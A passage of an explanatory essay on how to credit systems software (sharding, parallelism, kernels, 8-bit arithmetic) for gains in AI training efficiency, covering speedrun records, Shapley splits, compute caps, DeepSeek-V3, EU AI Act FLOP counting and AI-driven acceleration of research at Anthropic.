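| February 2 | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic | 1.04 |
| February 5 | 2.76 | Batch twice as large | 1.06 |
| March 3 | 2.02 | Different dataset | 1.37 |
| March 9 | 1.80 | Changes found by an automated research program | 1.12 |

On a logarithmic scale, the new dataset accounts for more than half of the total and 8-bit arithmetic for about 8%. The switch to 8 bits also came with a slightly deeper model, so even this breakdown doesn't fully separate the changes. The model learned slightly less from each 8-bit step, but each step took much less time, and the 4% is the net effect. Timing the whole run captures both effects, whereas a FLOP count would show only the harm to learning and a utilization figure only the change in speed.

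In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach, who led the ablation study that compared transformers with LSTMs, tried to isolate the systems share of the cost reduction for an earlier replication of GPT-2. Gundlach starts from an original training cost of $43,000 to $50,000 and a replication cost of $672 in 2024. Dividing the original cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP leaves about $1,400 to $1,700, so other improvements must have reduced the cost by a further factor of a little over 2. Gundlach estimates this factor at 2.25 but warns that some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

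One of those inputs, Gundlach's hardware factor, looks too high because it uses a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for an H100, twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. With the lower speed, hardware improved about 5.5-fold instead of 11-fold, and the factor left for systems work doubles to about 4.5.

### Speed records on fixed hardware

An account doesn't need to adjust for chip prices if everyone uses the same machine. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

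Many of the records involved systems work, including better parallelization and faster kernels. But Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP of each record and found that improvements other than FLOP reductions contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole period, or about 3% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This result may not generalize. The first version already used FlashAttention and other fast software, so the largest systems gains had come before the contest began. In a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, the difference between the fall in time and the fall in FLOP was larger. Some systems work may also have offset drops in chip utilization caused by changes that reduced the arithmetic.

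MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, also measures how long it takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. In its closed division, all entrants train the same reference model, so the results mostly reflect hardware and systems software together.

More recent speedrun records have come from a different kind of change. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens). This sixfold gain was larger than all previous gains since 2025 combined.

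In Brunborg's list of earlier records, the time fell from 178.7 to 178 seconds, or by 0.4%, when contestants replaced the all-reduce of gradients with a reduce-scatter, the communication step behind sharding. ZeRO builds on the same operation, but at 16 bytes per parameter, a model of 124 million parameters needs only about 2 GB of model state. Every H100 can hold a full copy, so the contest can't measure the main benefit of sharding, which is making larger models trainable. Gundlach similarly calls much of the work on FlashAttention and better parallelism "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing".

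The choice of hardware can also change the result of a fixed-target account. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since GPT-2's original training. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, including gains from BF16 arithmetic and FlashAttention, while Gundlach estimates a reduction in cost of about 75-fold. Both estimate that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing each total by that range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for other gains in Whitfill's estimate and 2 to 3 in Gundlach's.

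Gundlach's assumption about H100 speed explains only part of this gap. Another likely reason is that old software would leave much of a modern chip unused, so an analyst who starts with the modern chip credits software for the gain from using the rest of it. Gundlach compares 2019 software on 2019 chips with 2024 software on 2024 chips, so much of the same improvement counts as better hardware.

All these accounts leave out the cost of finding the improvements. METR (2026) estimated from two interviews and an AI model's judgments that making the speedrun 1% faster takes around 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400. At nanochat's server price of $24 an hour, an 85-second run costs 57 cents, so a 1% speedup saves less than a cent per run. On a run that costs $100 million, it would save $1 million.

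### The largest practical run

To record enabling contributions, an account must let run size vary. An analyst could fix the type of chip, the connections between chips and a minimum utilization, then ask how large a run can get before utilization falls below the minimum. The minimum is necessary because offloading can make even very large models fit on one chip if the developer is willing to wait.

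The training times that Narayanan and colleagues estimated for a model of GPT-3's size can serve as an example. For 300 billion tokens on A100 chips, they correspond to these values of MFU:

| Chips | Full sharding alone | Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 34% | 36% |
| 768 | 21% | 35% |
| 1,536 | 10% | 33% |

If utilization must be at least 30%, full sharding alone qualifies only at 384 chips, while the combined method still qualifies at 1,536, the largest number tested. Better software thus increases the practical cluster size at least fourfold. A FLOP-based measure would record no gain, because the model and the number of tokens are the same in every case.

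The factor of four depends on the chosen minimum and on the batch size, which Narayanan and colleagues kept constant. If the minimum were 10%, both methods would qualify at 1,536 chips and the comparison would show no difference.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of the compute at which utilization starts to fall is a frontier measure of this kind. Such measures can be very sensitive to assumptions. In this case, a different assumption about batch sizes moved the threshold by a factor of more than 100.

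The largest run anyone has carried out is easier to look up but harder to interpret, because it reflects budgets as well as software. A record parameter count may only reflect a switch from dense to sparse models. Neither figure measures how good the trained model is. Converting size into loss would bring back the multiplier that becomes infinite when the smaller model can't reach the target.

### Dividing the credit between chips and software

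Even a precise measurement of useful computation doesn't determine how much of its growth is due to software. Suppose a developer expands a cluster from 1,000 chips to 4,000. The old software runs at 50% utilization on the small cluster but only 20% on the large one. New software runs at 50% on both. Multiplying chips by utilization gives the useful work per second, in units of one chip at full speed:

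| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 500 | 500 |
| 4,000 chips | 800 | 2,000 |

Useful work rises from 500 to 2,000, a factor of 4. Adding the chips first raises it to 800, and the software then raises it to 2,000. If the developer installs the software first, useful work stays at 500 until the chips are added, so the chips appear to provide the whole gain.

A Shapley split, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Since these gains multiply, the averaging uses logarithms. The software's share is the average of ln 2.5 and ln 1, or about 0.458, which is a factor of e^0.458 ≈ 1.58. Ho and colleagues used a Shapley split to divide progress in language models between compute and algorithms.

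| Method | Factor for chips | Factor for software | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips first | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Software first | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley split | 2.53 | 1.58 | 4 |
| Double counting | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the last row, each factor comes from the order that makes it largest. This would credit the developer with ten times as much useful work, when the cluster does only four times as much. Byrnes's 60–40–60 example illustrates the same mistake.

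The Shapley split avoids double counting, but 1.58 is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure the effect of anything the developer could do. A developer who owns 4,000 chips would gain a factor of 2.5 from the new software, while one who can't afford more than 1,000 would gain nothing. With the old software, matching the new system would take at least 10,000 chips, because utilization would probably fall below 20% as the cluster grew. So for a developer who needs that much computation, the new software replaces at least 6,000 chips.

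Publishing all four numbers from the first table would let readers calculate whichever share they need. Developers seldom have them all, since running outdated software on a new cluster uses expensive chip time. Experiments at Meta provide part of the comparison. Adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% at 2,048 chips, so counting chips first gives software a factor of 1.53. If tensor parallelism made no difference at 128 chips, its Shapley share would be about 1.24, and if it slowed the smaller cluster, the share would be lower.

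## What difference does the classification make to forecasts and compute policy?

Governments that try to control AI through its hardware need to know whether algorithmic progress would continue under those controls. That depends partly on which inventions count as algorithmic progress, because new learning methods and systems advances take different resources to develop. The classification also affects how regulators count the operations in a training run and how forecasters treat training software written by AI.

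### Caps on operations and caps on hardware

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he used the original publication to add up the FLOP used in its experiments and work out the combined speed of the hardware.

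Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of FLOP to develop, and eight of those nine, including ZeRO, are systems techniques. Sharding doesn't change the result of training, so testing ZeRO only required timing some training steps, but those steps ran on a cluster of 400 V100s with a peak speed of about 50,000 trillion FLOP/s. The experiments that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP but ran on a single machine with eight chips, at about 85 trillion FLOP/s.

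A government could cap the number of operations a developer performs in a given period (a FLOP cap) or the combined speed of the chips the developer owns (a hardware cap). Barnett mentions 10^21 FLOP a month as an example of a FLOP cap. The table shows how many of the innovations in his data would have fitted within a total of 10^21 FLOP, and how many within 8,000 trillion FLOP/s, or about eight H100s. He has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations.

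| Type of innovation | Within the FLOP cap | Within the hardware cap |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically equivalent to an older method | 11 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| All others | 7 of 23 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 18 of 36 | 14 of 23 |

The first row consists mostly of sharding, parallelism and memory-saving methods, including FlashAttention. The FLOP cap would block half of all innovations if these methods count as algorithmic progress, and 70% if they don't. Excluding them has the opposite effect for the hardware cap, lowering the share it blocks from 39% to 10%.

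The 10% figure is probably too low, because large experiments are overrepresented among the innovations without hardware figures. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for instance, took 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, which would take eight H100s at 40% utilization about a year and a half.

Barnett himself counts all 36 innovations. He found that a FLOP cap at the level of GPT-2's training compute, or a hardware cap of eight H100s, would each have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But the compute needed to develop an innovation is growing each year, by a factor of about 2.5 for FLOP and 2.1 for hardware. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might start to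 slow progress.

The catalog covers only the experiments reported in the original publications, so it misses failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap could economize or run their chips for longer. The counts also give every innovation the same weight, so ZeRO counts as much as SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens. Barnett suggests that future work could weight innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, but for ZeRO that gain is 1.

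A hardware cap would also remove much of the reason to invent new forms of parallelism, because a developer limited to eight chips has little use for a method that coordinates thousands. Offloading, however, would become more valuable.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also concludes that hardware controls can't stop algorithmic progress, but with a different argument. It separates compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. None of its seven examples is a form of sharding or model parallelism. The closest is FlashAttention, which it classifies as compute-independent. It gives FlashAttention a formal gain of 1 and lists a practical speedup of 2 to 4 times separately. In its experiment with a model of about 110 million parameters, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the number of steps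 needed.

However, the study treats speed inconsistently. Its estimate of up to 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing two models' chip-hours, and its estimate for sparse attention uses the time per training step. By that standard, FlashAttention's gain in the experiment would be about 1.5. The experiments are also too small to support strong conclusions about frontier training. Even the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 between a model of 50 million parameters and one of 110 million. Sharding would presumably count as compute-dependent, since it does nothing for a model that fits comfortably on one chip.

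### DeepSeek-V3 and slower connections

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. The H800 has slower connections between chips, which should have been a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model that constantly sends activations from chip to chip.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, compared with 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse performance. The FLOP counts differ by almost the same factor. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives:

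| Model | Training compute | Useful FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 327 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 341 trillion |

DeepSeek got nearly as much useful work from an hour on an H800 as Meta did from an hour on an H100. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and arranged the pipeline so that most communication took place during computation. They also avoided tensor parallelism, which depends heavily on fast connections. Part of the result came from 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, so the H800's slower connections may still have slowed DeepSeek's training somewhat.

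A FLOP-based measure of algorithmic progress would count the elevenfold saving in operations but not the work that made up for the slower connections. An analyst relying on it could easily overestimate how much a limit on connection speed would hold a developer back.

Software can't supply missing chips, though. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, never money. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's reported training figures.

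### Which operations EU rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count that compute. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

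Under the guidelines, developers need not count the operations spent recomputing activations to save memory. This recomputation adds a third to a run's operations under full checkpointing, so the exemption keeps runs between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 model FLOP below the 10^25 threshold. Without it, a developer could move a model below the threshold by training it on chips with more memory. Still, the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so the exemption's effect is only slightly larger than the permitted error.

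Under the guidelines, developers should also count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold whether the chips multiply 16-bit or 4-bit numbers. Kumar and colleagues' formula weights operations by their bit width, so the 4-bit run would count as only 5 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. But the loss of a large model trained in 4 bits is usually within about 1% of the 16-bit result, so the two models would probably be about equally capable. If the threshold is meant to identify capable models, counting operations equally makes more sense than weighting them by precision.

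Developers can still make mistakes with precision when they calculate compute from their hardware. The European Commission lets them multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed and the utilization, but it doesn't specify which number format the peak refers to. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who trained in 8 bits could get twice the correct figure by combining the 8-bit peak with a utilization measured against the 16-bit peak. The utilization also has to be model FLOPs utilization (MFU), not hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU).

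Compute spent on research into more efficient training techniques, such as experiments with better parallelism, doesn't count toward the threshold if it helps the model only through what people learned from it.

The compute threshold does not adjust for algorithmic efficiency, so as methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing it. A regulator could correct for this by setting the threshold in effective compute, but would then have to leave utilization out of the efficiency factor to avoid counting it twice.

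### When AI improves the training software

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

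Whether better training software counts toward the second condition depends on the unit used to measure compute. If AI agents raise utilization and Anthropic measures compute in FLOP, the gain looks like growth in compute, although AI caused it. If Anthropic measures compute in chip-hours, the gain looks like progress in research.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team with access to internal data estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate relies on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

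*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and is 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

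Benchmark scores alone can't show whether AI improved the learning algorithms, the data or the training software. But a rough calculation suggests that higher utilization can't be the main cause of faster progress for long. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If capabilities rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress requires effective compute to grow 225-fold (15²) a year, an extra factor of 15 every year. Raising utilization from 40% to the maximum of 100% would supply a factor of 2.5, and only once.

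Training software can also speed up research indirectly. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, treats capabilities as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements that researchers find. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each. Cotra uses this model to estimate that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by a factor of 4 to 9 to double overall progress, and perhaps 10 by now because ideas get harder to find. In the same model, software that raised hardware utilization in experiments by 50% would speed up discovery by a factor of √1.5, or about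 22%.

Evidence that AI writes a lot of code doesn't show how much better training software has become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated what the 8-fold increase would imply if each line were as useful as before. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under one standard model.

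Lines of code are a particularly poor measure for kernels, because a kernel can be short and its value may lie only in its speed. Timing a training run is more informative, as was done for the automated research program that sped up nanochat, but that speedup came from both better learning and faster software.

The view that systems gains run out fits a scenario in which AI takes over research while the number of chips stays fixed. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho describes the main question as how much efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If it improves by a factor of 2^r, progress accelerates when r is above 1, and published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. For utilization alone, r has to approach zero as chips near their peak speed. Ho also says the largest measured gains may come from methods that work best in large runs, which AI researchers couldn't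 exploit without more training compute. He leans toward expecting this bottleneck to be strong, but gives roughly a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year.

Systems work has an advantage in that scenario too, because better software for running trained models lets the same chips support more AI researchers. Ho treats this as separate from training efficiency, so a forecast based only on training FLOP would miss it.

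If the number of chips keeps growing, the ceiling on utilization matters less, because AI that quickly solves each larger cluster's communication problems lets a company use its new chips sooner. These gains can continue until runs approach the latency limit, as long as companies can buy and power more chips. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

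Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration therefore need to specify what is accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth rate of effective compute, but still reported signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently. Under that definition, software that let a company use far more chips in one run would count toward the acceleration, even if the FLOP needed for a given result stayed the same.
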